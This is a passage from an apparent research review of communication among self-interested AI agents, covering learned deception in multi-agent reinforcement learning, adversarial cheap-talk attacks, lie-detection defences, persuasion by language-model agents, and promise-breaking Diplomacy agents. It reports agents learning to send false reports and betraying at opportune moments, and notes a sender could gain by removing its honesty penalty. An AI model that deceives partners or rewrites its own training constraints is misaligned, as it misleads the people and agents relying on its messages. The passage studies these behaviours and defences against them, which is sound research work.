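Communication barely changed the total return in the two coverage tasks but greatly reduced it in path planning, although the team's losses look similar across the tasks. In coverage, the self-interested agent and its five partners earned about 339 points together when it was silent and 332 when it sent messages. In split coverage, the total was 265 either way. Almost all the cells the agent gained were cells that the others lost. In path planning, the total fell from about 438 to 171 when the agent sent messages. It gained 20 points and each of its 15 partners lost 19, so its partners together lost about 14 points for every point it gained.

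The path-planning team would probably have been better off without a communication channel. A team trained without one earned 22.4 per member, compared with 8.9 for members who listened to the self-interested agent.

### Were the messages lies?

To find out what the messages contained, Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a separate network, the interpreter, to reconstruct what a team member had seen from the message it sent. The reconstructions were accurate for team members, but when they applied the interpreter to the self-interested agent, its messages decoded into a false picture of which cells it had visited in the coverage tasks and a false goal in path planning. A second interpreter, applied to what receivers had computed from all their incoming messages, showed that the false reports had distorted the receivers' estimates of the area already covered.

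A poor reconstruction could also mean that the agent had switched to a code of its own, which the interpreter had never learned. But the frozen team could read messages only in the code it had developed in the first phase, and in that code these messages were false. Together with the drop in the team's returns, this is good evidence of deception.

As a control, Blumenkamp and Prorok placed the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided map and the team in the other half, while leaving the communication network connected. The agent could still send false reports, but it had no cells to gain by doing so, and its messages made no difference to anyone's return. The training method therefore doesn't produce harmful messages by itself. Harm appeared when the agents competed for the same cells, or for the same routes in path planning.

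### What the self-interested agent had to work with

Manipulation was unusually easy in this experiment, partly because the partners' policies were frozen while the self-interested agent trained. The agent trained for between 2 and 7.5 times as many steps as the team had, against partners that relied fully on its messages. When the team trained again, the agent's return fell below what it had been without communication, and the team recovered most of its losses.

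This is roughly what we would expect from equilibrium theory in the coverage tasks. The total was almost constant, so the game between the self-interested agent and the team was close to zero-sum. If the team could act as a single player, the agent could not gain from its messages for long. In practice, receivers have to learn to ignore those messages, because they combine all incoming messages before using them and cannot just delete one sender's.

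The retraining result has the opposite weakness, because the team adapted to a self-interested agent that was not adapting in return. We know that the team can recover from one learned set of lies, but not whether the agent would then learn new ones, or whether the two sides would keep cycling through strategies as in the coin-guessing game.

The other feature is less visible. Ordinary policy-gradient learning makes an agent's own actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. Blumenkamp and Prorok's agent, n, instead followed the gradient

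E[ Σ_j ∇ log π_j(a_j | z) A_n ]

Here z is the agents' observations, π_j(a_j | z) is the probability that agent j takes action a_j, and A_n is how much better agent n did than expected. The gradient ∇ is taken with respect to agent n's parameters. The sum runs over all agents, including the frozen ones, which matters because their action probabilities depend on n's messages. The algorithm can therefore work backwards through their networks to find how a message should change to make the actions that benefited n more likely.

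Unlike the error signals that can train a sender to be helpful, this gradient is weighted by the sender's own advantage, so its goal remains selfish. The gradient gives the sender information about how its partners will react. An independent learner would instead have to send messages, observe the rewards that followed, and work out which of many messages had affected them. It might eventually learn the same lies, but the experiment does not show how long that would take or whether it would happen before the partners had learned to be suspicious.

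The result supports the claim that an agent needs no motive beyond its own reward to learn deception when resources are contested and its partners are trusting and have fixed policies. The result is weak evidence about how often deception would appear among agents that learn separately and at the same time.

### Choosing when to speak

*Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar, 2018) introduced IC3Net, a system in which agents can withhold information but cannot lie. At every step, each agent opens or closes a gate that controls whether it shares its hidden state, the network's running summary of what the agent has seen.

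In their main test of the gate, predators with limited vision search a grid for a prey that never moves. Each predator loses 0.05 points per step until it finds the prey. After that it earns a reward that depends on n, the number of predators already there:

| Setting | Reward per step at the prey | With one predator | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.05n | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Mixed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
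| Competitive | 0.05/n | 0.05 | 0.017 |

The prey, which could also speak, earned 0.05 per step until a predator caught it. It learned to keep its gate closed in all three settings, though this took longer when the predators were cooperative. The predators spoke almost constantly in the cooperative setting and rarely in the competitive one. Competitive predators spoke mostly before they had reached the prey. Once a predator is there, speaking can only attract other predators, which reduces its reward.

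The channel still helped agents with individual rewards in the mixed setting, where predators neither gain nor lose when others arrive. IC3Net agents found the prey in 8.9 steps on the smallest grid and 52.4 on the largest, compared with 16.5 and 75.0 for agents that had individual rewards but no channel. Competition over the prey made predators stop talking, and the timing of their silence fits that explanation well.

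The prey's silence is probably the clearest evidence here of a self-interested sender learning to protect information. However, the prey could do little except communicate honestly or stay silent. Each agent's gate was trained on that agent's own reward, but the shared hidden states were trained partly on the rewards of the agents that received them, and all the agents used the same network parameters. An agent therefore had little opportunity to develop misleading messages of its own.

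Studies like this one were rare. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) classifies learned-communication systems by the rewards their agents receive. It lists only IC3Net under conflicting rewards, and five systems, including IC3Net, under self-interested rewards. The survey also notes that most studies using StarCraft, a strategy game between opposing armies, train only one side.

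### Messages that the other team can hear

*Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Communication Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, Van Wijnsberghe et al., 2021) studies communication that opponents may overhear. Two predators chase two prey, and each predator has to stay close to one particular prey, but only its teammate knows which one. Each predator can send a single number per step, which the prey can hear in some experiments but not in others. A prey that understands the messages can find out which predator is after it.

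Rewards are negative because predators lose points for being far from their targets, so values closer to zero are better. Each value is the average of five training runs.

| | Average over training | Best point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Predators see their own targets | −50.9 | −18.6 |
| Private messages | −64.5 | −17.6 |
| Messages the prey can hear | −129.2 | −24.0 |
| No messages | −119.8 | −43.6 |

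Private messages were nearly as good as seeing the target directly. Messages that the prey could hear were much less useful. Averaged over training, they were no better than silence, which scored 9 points higher, a small difference next to standard deviations of around 70. At the best point of each run, they were clearly better than silence. I would trust the average more as a guide to how useful an overheard channel is while both sides keep learning, because the best point may be a moment when the predators happened to be ahead of the prey.

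In the three-player heads-or-tails game, an overheard message was worthless because it contained only a plan that the opponent could counter. These predators need messages to know whom to chase, so a message can still be worth sending even if it is overheard.

Vanneste and colleagues found that the predators did not learn to hide anything from the prey and used a clear code in both the private and the overheard condition. The training method may be partly responsible. Each predator improved its messages using gradients from its teammate's network, which reflect how a message helped the teammate but not how it helped the prey. Being overheard affected training only by lowering the predators' rewards generally, which gave them little indication that their messages were the cause.

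Agents can learn to hide a message if they share a secret. In a task from *Cooperative and Competitive Biases for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a speaker and a listener share a random key, which works like a secretly agreed sequence of coin flips. An adversary sees the message but not the key. The pair gains when the listener reconstructs the original message and loses when the adversary does. With two of the training methods compared, the pair did well at first, but its rewards fell as the adversary improved, while rewards remained high with the paper's own method, F2DDPG.

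### Competition without conflict in the channel

Agents can appear to benefit from being overheard when the listeners are not really opponents. In *On Emergent Communication in Competitive Multi-Agent Teams* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), two teams each play a guessing game. One member of each team sees an object, and the other asks questions in an invented code to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Liang and colleagues added competition in three ways. A team could hear the other team's conversation, learn the other team's task, or receive a larger penalty for being wrong when the other team was right.

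The team that first reached perfect accuracy in training counted as the winner. The main result is the winners' accuracy on new objects, which was 65.7% if teams could overhear each other and 78.3% if the larger penalty also applied. When two teams trained separately and the experimenters picked the better one, its accuracy on them was 57.8%. Liang and colleagues conclude that competition leads to better and more informative communication.

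The losing teams' results make this less convincing. They scored 38.3% when the teams trained separately, but 23.1% with overhearing and 28.3% with overhearing and the penalty. The average across winners and losers was 48% with separate training, 44% with overhearing, and 53% with overhearing and the penalty. Results varied widely between the ten runs, with standard deviations mostly between 10 and 29 points. Competition seems to have widened the gap between the teams at least as much as it improved communication. Liang and colleagues describe the losing team as an auxiliary that helps the winner at its own expense.

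A more basic problem for studying self-interested communication is that, with overhearing alone, a team's reward does not depend on the other team, so it has no reason to mislead an eavesdropper or keep quiet. Even with the larger penalty, a correct team earns the same whether its rival is right or wrong, and a team benefits from its rival's mistakes only when it has made one itself.

The same objection applies in a weaker form to Vanneste and colleagues' experiment. The prey are real opponents, but only the predators can speak, and the intended receiver has no reason to doubt the message because it comes from a teammate with the same goal. We can learn from experiments like these about secrecy and what agents lose by being overheard, but not whether agents with opposed interests would believe each other. Among the team studies here, only the prey in Singh and colleagues' experiment had to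 choose whether to speak to agents it would rather not help.

### Attackers

Some researchers replace the self-interested agent with an attacker that is rewarded for harming a victim. *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, by Chris Lu and colleagues, studies an extreme case in which the victim is a single agent learning an ordinary task, and the attacker can only add a message to what the victim observes. The attacker cannot change the task or the victim's rewards, hide anything from the victim, or look inside the victim's network. The message is a fixed function of what the victim can already see, so it never contains new information.

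An ideal learner would ignore such a message, and in equilibrium it should have no effect. But a neural network has to learn to ignore an input, and until it does, that input affects how the network generalises from one situation to others. The attacker exploits this by training over the whole learning process of many victims, adjusting its messages according to how well each victim ends up doing. Lu and colleagues found that the right messages could make a victim learn much worse, or better if the sender's goal was to help. The messages could also train the victim to respond to them in ways that the attacker could use after training.

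This extends LOLA's idea from a partner's next learning step to its whole course of learning. It also shows that the freedom to ignore messages, which Jaques and colleagues relied on, protects an agent less than it seems to. The victim could ignore the messages and had good reason to, but it still had to learn to do so, and the messages were designed to interfere with its learning.

Self-interested agents would not necessarily do the same. An attacker will give up any amount of its own reward to cause harm, whereas a self-interested agent causes harm only when it gains from doing so. On Blumenkamp and Prorok's divided map, the self-interested agent's messages had no effect, but an attacker on the far side of the wall would still have had reason to send the team false maps. In path planning, an attacker would gain nothing from reaching its own goal and might do more harm by stopping in a busy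 corridor. Self-interested agents may also tell the truth when interests overlap, which a pure attacker would do only to set up a later deception.

Attacks can help estimate how badly a channel could fail. The estimate is only as good as the attacker's search for harmful messages, and it applies only to attackers with the same kind of access. To find out which of those failures self-interested agents would learn to cause, we need to train agents on their own rewards.

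### Checking words against actions

Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, used Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task to test a defence against agents that lie out of self-interest. The defence is based on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. The receiver predicts what it would do if it saw what the sender reports, then checks whether the sender acts similarly.

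Suppose agent j reports the observation s_j and then takes action a_j. Agent i, the receiver, calculates

ρ̂ = V(s_j, π_i(s_j)) − V(s_j, a_j)

where π_i(s_j) is the action i would have chosen in that situation and V is its estimate of how good an action is. If ρ̂ is above a threshold, the action doesn't fit the report. An agent that claims the cells to its east are already covered, for example, has some explaining to do if it then heads east. Receivers begin by trusting everyone completely, and their trust in each sender rises or falls with its record of consistent and inconsistent actions.

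Piazza and Behzadan compared this consistency check with a filter that learns what normal messages look like and rejects unusual ones. The two did about equally well against the original team's liar. Retraining changed the team's own messages, and the filter began to reject honest ones. The consistency check still worked, because it depends on what agents do rather than on what their messages look like. When the experimenters made the self-interested agent send correct messages, the team did about as well as when it received nothing from that agent, so the false messages had caused most of the damage.

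The method requires that receivers can see what senders do and that a third party confirms where they are. Honest agents must also all use the same policy, or at least know each other's, because an unusual action may otherwise mean only that the sender follows a different policy. Even with identical policies, the check led receivers to distrust honest agents more often than to trust the liar. That may be acceptable against an attacker, but it is a serious drawback when self-interested agents have something useful to tell each other.

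The self-interested agent in these tests had also learned to lie to receivers that never checked. If it trained against the consistency check, it might learn to act consistently with its lies, such as by staying away from cells it had falsely reported as covered. It would then have to give up some of the cells it was lying to get.

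## Experiments that make messages credible

Piazza and Behzadan's consistency check makes lies easier to detect without changing the game. Other experiments change the game so that agents no longer gain from lying, by letting a sender commit to a reporting rule, making agreements binding, or adding agents that retaliate when others break promises. Each of these arrangements has to be enforced, and in most of the experiments the experimenters did this, not the agents.

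### Committing to a reporting rule

In 2011, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced Bayesian persuasion with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) use the same example in *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for every conviction, correct or not. Without further information, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

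Cheap talk does not help the prosecutor. She wants a conviction in every case and always sends a message most likely to produce one, so all the messages she uses must lead to the same conviction rate. If that rate were above zero, the judge would have to think guilt at least 50% likely after every message. But the judge's beliefs must average 30%, so the conviction rate is zero.

Now suppose the prosecutor can commit in advance to a rule for what she will report. In the original story, she does this by choosing an investigation, such as forensic tests, whose results the judge will see. Her best rule gives a guilty report for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get guilty reports. The judge knows the rule, so a guilty report means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough to convict. The conviction rate is 60%,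 twice what full honesty would achieve.

The figure of 3/7 comes from an obedience constraint. Let P(s) be the prior probability of state s, φ(a | s) the probability that the sender recommends action a in that state, and w(s, a) the receiver's payoff. The receiver follows the recommendation if, for every alternative a′,

Σ_s P(s) φ(a | s) [ w(s, a) − w(s, a′) ] ≥ 0

If the prosecutor reports a share q of innocent defendants as guilty, conviction requires 0.3 − 0.7q ≥ 0, so q can be at most 3/7. This constraint closely resembles the condition for a correlated equilibrium, with the committed sender (here, the prosecutor) as the mediator.

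The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the reports. With them, the judge makes 30 correct convictions and 40 correct acquittals. This is not manipulation in the sense used here, because the reports leave the judge no worse off. They do harm 30 innocent defendants, whom an uninformed judge would have acquitted.

Commitment is valuable to the prosecutor because without it she would be tempted to lie more. Once the judge trusted her reports, she would want to report the other 40 innocent defendants as guilty too, and the judge would then stop listening. The example assumes that something prevents her from lying more.

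### Training a sender to restrain itself

In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to get learning agents to reach the same kind of outcome without an announced commitment. In their simplest task, a professor writes recommendation letters for students, a third of whom are strong. An employer gets a reward of 1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets 1 for each hire. The letter is a single symbol, 0 or 1, which has no meaning at first.

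| The professor's letters | Professor's average reward | Employer's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Recommend all strong students and just under half of the weak ones | just under 2/3 | just above 0 |

Lin and colleagues made two changes to the sender's training. One was a "signalling gradient":

E[ W(s, a) ( ∇ log π(a | o, σ) + ∇ log φ(σ | s, o) ) ]

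Here W(s, a) is the sender's expected return when the receiver takes action a in state s, and φ is the sender's policy for choosing the signal σ. The receiver's policy, π, depends on its own observation o and the signal. The gradient is with respect to the sender's parameters. The part with φ is ordinary policy-gradient learning. The part with π is computed by backpropagating through the receiver's network, as in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment, so the sender needs access to the receiver's policy.

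The other change was an extended obedience constraint. Under this constraint, whenever the sender uses a signal, the receiver's usual reaction to it should be at least as good for the receiver as its usual reaction to any other signal. If the sender violates this condition, a penalty, weighted by the experimenters, pushes its policy back towards meeting it.

Lin and colleagues compared five training methods, using at least 15 random seeds for each. Senders that followed only their own reward ended up writing uninformative letters and getting no hires, with or without the signalling gradient. When they added the obedience constraint, senders with and without the gradient both reached the outcome in the last row of the table. An older method called DIAL, which trains the sender with error signals from the receiver, produced honest letters.

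These results fit the theory well. Only a third of students are strong, and the employer hires a student only if they are at least 50% likely to be strong, so the argument about the prosecutor rules out informative cheap talk here too. DIAL's sender was honest because its training never used its own reward. With the obedience constraint, the professor could mislead the employer about some weak students, but not about so many that the letters became worthless.

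Lin and colleagues say that their approach does without the commitment assumption because the agents can learn about each other through repeated interaction, but the senders that failed also interacted repeatedly. The successful senders differed in that their training enforced a penalty that protected the receiver. This penalty also benefits the sender, as the professor earns almost 2/3 instead of nothing, so a developer might choose to include it. However, a sender that could change its own training objective would gain by removing the penalty once the receiver trusted its messages, at least until the receiver adapted.

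The constraint also affects how the agents share the gains. A far-sighted employer might refuse to hire anyone, even when each recommendation is worth following, to force the professor to be more honest. Lin and colleagues therefore consider requiring that the signals benefit the receiver by some minimum margin. Larger margins and heavier penalties made the letters more honest, up to a point. The division of rewards therefore depended partly on numbers the experimenters chose, not only on what the agents could get from each other.

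In a second task, the receiver moved around a small grid and could see only its own position. It was rewarded for reaching green apples, while the sender was rewarded when the receiver reached red ones and was given the positions of both. Lin and colleagues found that the signalling gradient was essential here, though it had made no difference in the recommendation-letter task. A signal that moves the receiver across the grid changes where it starts its next move, whereas hiring one student does not affect the next hiring decision.

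### Persuasion in English

Li and colleagues applied the same ideas to language-model agents, using the letters, the courtroom and an example in which police tell drivers about their patrols. The professor, for example, reads a description of a student and writes an actual letter. The method leaves the models fixed and searches for better prompts, such as instructions about tone. At each step, it looks for a prompt that does well against the other side's current mix of prompts, adds it to a pool and recalculates both mixes.

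The method represents commitment by copying the parts of the sender's prompt that shape its messages into the receiver's prompt, so the receiver can see the rule behind the messages. It also includes a penalty based on the obedience constraint. Li and colleagues first had a language model convert each message into a clear signal for or against, as in the original examples, and the method reproduced the known solutions. It did slightly worse when they left the messages as free text.

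Removing the obedience penalty substantially changed the frequency of lying, but removing the commitment had little effect. The researchers suggest that a sender in a long-running game may develop something like commitment on its own, because it needs a reputation for credibility. That explanation is weak for these tests because each game lasted a single step. It seems more likely that the penalty was already restraining the sender, so it mattered little whether the receiver could read the rule.

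The models' earlier training also influenced how honest they were. They had difficulty hiding information, so Li and colleagues had another model judge how well each message concealed the truth and let the sender revise it. The sender's honesty rose and fell during the search for prompts. These swings disappeared with a version of Llama that lacked the usual alignment training, but that model was less reliably honest about strong students and guilty defendants. We therefore cannot attribute the honesty in these experiments to the game's incentives alone.

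In another version, the same receiver played five rounds and could see the history. The sender tended to be honest at first, then learned that deception increased its reward, and later lied less because too much lying provoked retaliation. The receiver therefore seems to have partly enforced honesty. Li and colleagues suggest that persuasion becomes a kind of bargaining in this setting, since a receiver can reject the sender's rule by ignoring its messages.

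### Agreements about actions

A binding agreement instead restricts what agents do after they talk. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied such agreements among three competing players. Two players can often gain at the third's expense by working together, but each may also want to betray the other. They call this an alliance dilemma if the two would face a social dilemma when the third player's policy is fixed. Their definition of a social dilemma is slightly broader than the one given earlier and also includes the stag hunt. Of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games with two actions each, 54% contained an alliance dilemma.

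One experiment used a game called Gifting, in which three learning agents each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. Whoever holds the most chips at the end gets a reward of 1, which tied players share. If everyone discards, each gets 1/3. Two players who exchange chips can get 1/2 each, but each would rather receive a chip and give nothing back.

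Independent learners soon discarded everything. When the experimenters replaced one learner with a program that copied its partner's gifts, the partner started to give chips and got 1/2. That learner could take advantage of a reliable partner, but independent learners did not become reliable partners for each other.

Hughes and colleagues then added a contract channel. At every step, each agent could name a partner, an action it wanted from that partner and an action it promised in return. If two agents submitted matching contracts, the environment allowed them only the actions they had promised. When only two agents had the channel, they learned to exchange chips, and each got 1/2 while the third got nothing. When all three had it, they competed for partners, and those that signed more contracts tended to collect more chips.

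The total reward in this game is always 1, so the channel could only change how the players shared it. The excluded player would have been better off if nobody had been able to make contracts. Players could not lie about an agreed action because the environment carried it out, as with the binding proposals in Cao and colleagues' negotiation game.

In a second version, agents could break their contracts, but they lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize, if they did not take the promised action within six steps. At the start of training, agents acted almost at random and broke most of their contracts, so before they could learn to keep a contract, they learned to avoid the penalty by never signing one.

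To prevent this, the experimenters made agents propose a randomly chosen contract with a probability of at least 0.5 at each training step when two of them were free to sign. The agents first signed contracts to discard chips and later signed contracts to exchange them. They eventually formed two-player alliances without forced proposals, though they exchanged fewer chips than when the environment enforced the contracts directly. The agents learned to keep promises and choose useful ones, but the experimenters had imposed the fine and forced the early proposals.

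### Contracts that transfer rewards

Agents may also have no reason to accept an agreement about actions. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody cleans the river, an agent gains nothing by signing a contract that requires it to clean the river while the others eat. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) therefore lets an agent propose a contract that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions. If everyone accepts, the transfers happen automatically, but the agents can still choose any action.

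For example, suppose the two players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma agree that a player who defects pays the other 2.5 points. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

| With the contract | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defects | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Once the contract is signed, each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does, and both prefer signing (3 each) to refusing (1 each). Unlike a plain promise to cooperate, the contract changes the payoffs, so it can make a new outcome stable.

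Christoffersen and colleagues considered games in which every agent observes the full state, one agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. They proved that every subgame-perfect equilibrium achieves the highest possible total reward if contracts can depend on every state and every combination of actions, with payments large enough to outweigh any gain from deviating. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its policy from any later state onwards, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out.

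The proof relies on the proposer's self-interest. Other agents will accept any contract that gives them at least what they would get by refusing. The proposer can therefore offer them exactly that and keep the rest, so it earns most by making the total as large as possible. In the prisoner's dilemma above, it could also demand a signing fee of 2. Its partner would then get 3 − 2 = 1, the same as without a contract, and the proposer would get 3 + 2 = 5. The contract raises the total from 2 to 6, and the proposer gets the whole increase.

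The result depends on having a single proposer. If several agents can make proposals, equilibria may no longer maximise the total, because an agent might change the course of the game to get a stronger bargaining position for the next proposal. Limiting the transfers could make the outcome fairer but might also lower the total.

Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in groups of two, four and eight agents. They compared them with three alternatives: training the agents separately, using a single controller for all agents, and "gifting", where agents can give away reward but cannot commit to doing so. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts led to full cooperation at all three group sizes, while separately trained agents and agents with gifting did much worse. Gifting cannot create new Nash equilibria, because an agent that has already benefited has no reason to give reward away.

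Standard training with contracts worked less well in the larger versions of Cleanup. An agent cannot judge a proposal until it can predict how all the agents will behave under it, and early in training none can. The researchers therefore first trained agents under randomly chosen contracts, then fixed their behaviour in the game and trained them only to make and accept proposals. In Cleanup, Harvest and a traffic game, this method almost always matched or outperformed the single controller. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the agents had enough space to avoid each other and separate training did best.

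The controller had to choose all the agents' actions at once, which becomes much harder to learn as the number of agents grows, so the agents could do better than the controller without exceeding the theoretical maximum.

The agents also had less to work out than the theorem might suggest, because the experimenters designed each type of contract around the known dilemma. The agents chose only the size of the payment and whether to accept. In Cleanup, the contract paid up to 0.2 for each piece of waste that an agent removed. In the traffic game, an ambulance could pay slower cars to let it through. These experiments show that self-interested learners can use a suitable contract when something else measures their behaviour and collects the payments, but not that they would discover which behaviour to pay for or create an institution to enforce the contract.

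Agents can also reward each other without signing anything. In MATE (mutual acknowledgement token exchange), which Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced in 2022, an agent sends its neighbours a token if it is no worse off than before. The token raises their reward. Each neighbour replies with a positive token if it is no worse off either, and otherwise with a negative one, which lowers the first agent's reward. An agent that gains at its neighbours' expense therefore risks a penalty when it sends tokens.

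MATE has a weakness: agents lose no reward by sending tokens. An agent also gains nothing directly by answering truthfully, and one that never sends the first token can avoid negative answers while still collecting tokens from others. MATE needs no central authority to measure behaviour, but its incentives depend on agents following the protocol their designers gave them.

### Punishing broken promises in Diplomacy

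Most agents cannot rely on their environment to enforce agreements, but they may be able to punish those who break them. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) examines this in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players can negotiate before each round of simultaneous moves, but the rules don't make them keep their word.

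The researchers started with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating people and then through reinforcement learning. They kept these policies fixed and added hand-designed negotiation algorithms. In one protocol, two agents could agree not to attack each other in the next turn, and in another they could agree on their exact moves. An agent simulated what might happen with and without each deal, and looked for deals that gave both sides a good improvement over no deal. Unlike Cicero, a Diplomacy agent from Meta, these agents did not negotiate in English.

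When agreements were binding, negotiating agents won up to 2.49 times as often as silent ones if they could agree on exact moves, and up to 1.56 times as often if they could only agree on peace. Their advantage grew with the number of other agents they could negotiate with.

Kramár and colleagues then introduced agents that could break their agreements. A "simple deviator" signed contracts and ignored them. A "conditional deviator" chose its best move on the assumption that its partner would keep the agreement, even if that move broke its own promise. Conditional deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. These agents were easy to exploit because they continued to trust deviators throughout the game.

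The researchers tested two defences. One kind of agent refused all further deals with anyone that had broken an agreement. The other, called a sanctioning agent, also tried to harm the offender. If V_i is the agent's own estimated chance of winning and V_j is the offender's, it chose its moves to maximise

V_i − V_j

for the rest of the game. Refusing further deals made breaking promises much less profitable, and sanctioning worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioners.

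A smarter deviator might wait for a good opportunity, so Kramár and colleagues built one with two adjustable thresholds. It kept every agreement until the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned the thresholds against six sanctioning agents.

| The tuned deviator | Peace agreements | Agreements on exact moves |
|---|---|---|
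| Agreements kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Games won after a betrayal | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a sanctioning agent | 1.7% more wins | 1.0% more wins |

The deviator was therefore almost always honest, but it lied when lying was most useful. Most agreements gave it little reason to cheat, so the share it kept is a poor measure of how far others could trust it. A partner would need to know how likely it was to keep an agreement when breaking it could decide the game.

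The sanctioners were not self-interested in the sense used here either, because they gave a negative weight to another agent's chance of winning. The researchers programmed this response and did not let the agents unlearn it. Each player would prefer somebody else to punish an offender, because punishing takes effort that the player could spend on its own position, and the other five players also benefit from a weakened rival. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was only close to an equilibrium, and warned that learning agents might stop punishing or start breaking agreements themselves.

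The experiment is good evidence that a credible threat of punishment can make a self-interested agent keep nearly all its promises, but much weaker evidence that a group of such agents would learn to provide that threat.

### Threats in repeated games

Punishment is easier to sustain when the same two agents meet repeatedly. Suppose they play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with discount factor γ, and one says it will cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Cooperating with this agent earns 3/(1 − γ). Defecting earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good if γ is 1/2 or more.

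When γ is 0.9, the choice between this conditional strategy and always defecting looks like a stag hunt.

| Total discounted reward | Cooperates conditionally | Always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates conditionally | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| Always defects | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

An agent that expects its partner to cooperate conditionally now does best by doing the same. A defector still gains if its partner believes a false promise, getting 14 instead of 10. But trusting the promise is much less risky than in the original stag hunt, because a deceived agent loses only one round before it starts to retaliate. Trust is the better choice if the chance that the partner means the promise is above 1/17, compared with 7/8 before. Talk can help agents agree on which form of cooperation and which threat of retaliation to use, but it doesn't create the threat.

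Jacob Crandall and colleagues built the algorithm S# around this idea (*Cooperating with machines*, 2018). As *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* explains, S# first calculates a set of strategies and then learns from experience which one to follow, instead of learning from scratch how to act in each situation. One strategy is the best response to the partner's past behaviour, and another guarantees the highest payoff S# can secure regardless of what the partner does. With others, S# proposes a compromise and punishes a partner that departs from it.

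The compromises need not be fair. In a game where two players repeatedly divide blocks of different shapes, the possible compromises include taking turns with the more valuable blocks, always insisting on them, and always letting the partner have them. S# can also exchange signals with its partner, which could shorten a long period of trial and error, since several compromises may be stable and the partner has to work out which one S# is offering.

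Crandall and colleagues report that S# formed cooperative relationships with people in five repeated games, and performed consistently well with other algorithms across all types of two-player games with two actions each. The algorithm learned which compromise to pursue, but its designers built in the strategies that punish deviations. The results are therefore evidence that cheap talk can work well alongside built-in threats, but weaker evidence about whether ordinary independent learners would develop such threats themselves.

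The games also had only two players, who could both see everything that mattered. A player that punishes its partner in such a game can recover the loss if the partner cooperates again. In Diplomacy, the punisher shares the benefit of renewed cooperation with five rivals, and it may never get another chance to cooperate with an agent that waited until turn 82 to betray it.

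## Language-model agents in short games

Language-model agents begin their first game with a working language, unlike agents that have to invent a code, so they can lie from the first round. Babbling is still an equilibrium, but language-model agents don't start there.

In the experiments below, the agents' self-interest also comes from an instruction rather than from training on the payoffs. The experimenters describe a game in a prompt, tell the agent to maximise its own score, and ask for an action, usually after a message. The agent's choice depends on its earlier training, that instruction and the history of play in the prompt. It can adapt during a game by reading the history, but it carries nothing over to the next game. The experiments therefore show how existing models treat messages, and give only indirect evidence of how a communication channel affects agents that learn from reward.

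### The human baseline

Because these models learn from human text, experiments with people are a natural comparison. Meta-analyses by David Sally (1995) and Daniel Balliet (2010) found that communication raises cooperation in social dilemmas. Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang (2006) found that when an informed sender advises a receiver, the sender tells more of the truth than equilibrium theory predicts. Lorè and colleagues cite this "overcommunication" and add that human receivers sometimes trust biased messages too much and sometimes too little.

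An agent that imitates human habits could easily be more honest and more trusting than one that considers only its own payoff. Talk does not always make people cooperate, though, as when players broke their promises in Charness's prisoner's dilemma.

### One word before a four-player hunt

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) tests four agents in a three-round stag hunt. Each agent gets 10 points if all four hunt stag, but if anyone hunts hare, the stag hunters get nothing. An agent that hunts hare always gets 3 points. In one condition, each agent can broadcast a single word before choosing.

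| Cooperation | No messages | One word each |
|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs of the same model family | 52.2% | 100% |

The models were Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. They quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds. Madmoun and Lahlou do not say how many of these games they ran.

The payoffs make this an easy case for cheap talk. A hare hunter gets 3 whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by persuading them to hunt stag. Aumann's objection that a player would announce "stag" whatever it planned therefore does not apply. Clark and colleagues' human subjects also responded strongly to announcements when false promises brought no gain. Hunting stag is also only moderately risky. If each of the other three players hunts stag independently with probability p, hunting stag yields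 10p³ on average, which exceeds 3 when p is above about 0.67.

The two conditions also differed in their prompts. Agents writing messages were told to send something that would help them coordinate, and were asked which word would convince the others. Agents without messages received no such encouragement, so some of the increase may come from the prompt rather than the channel.

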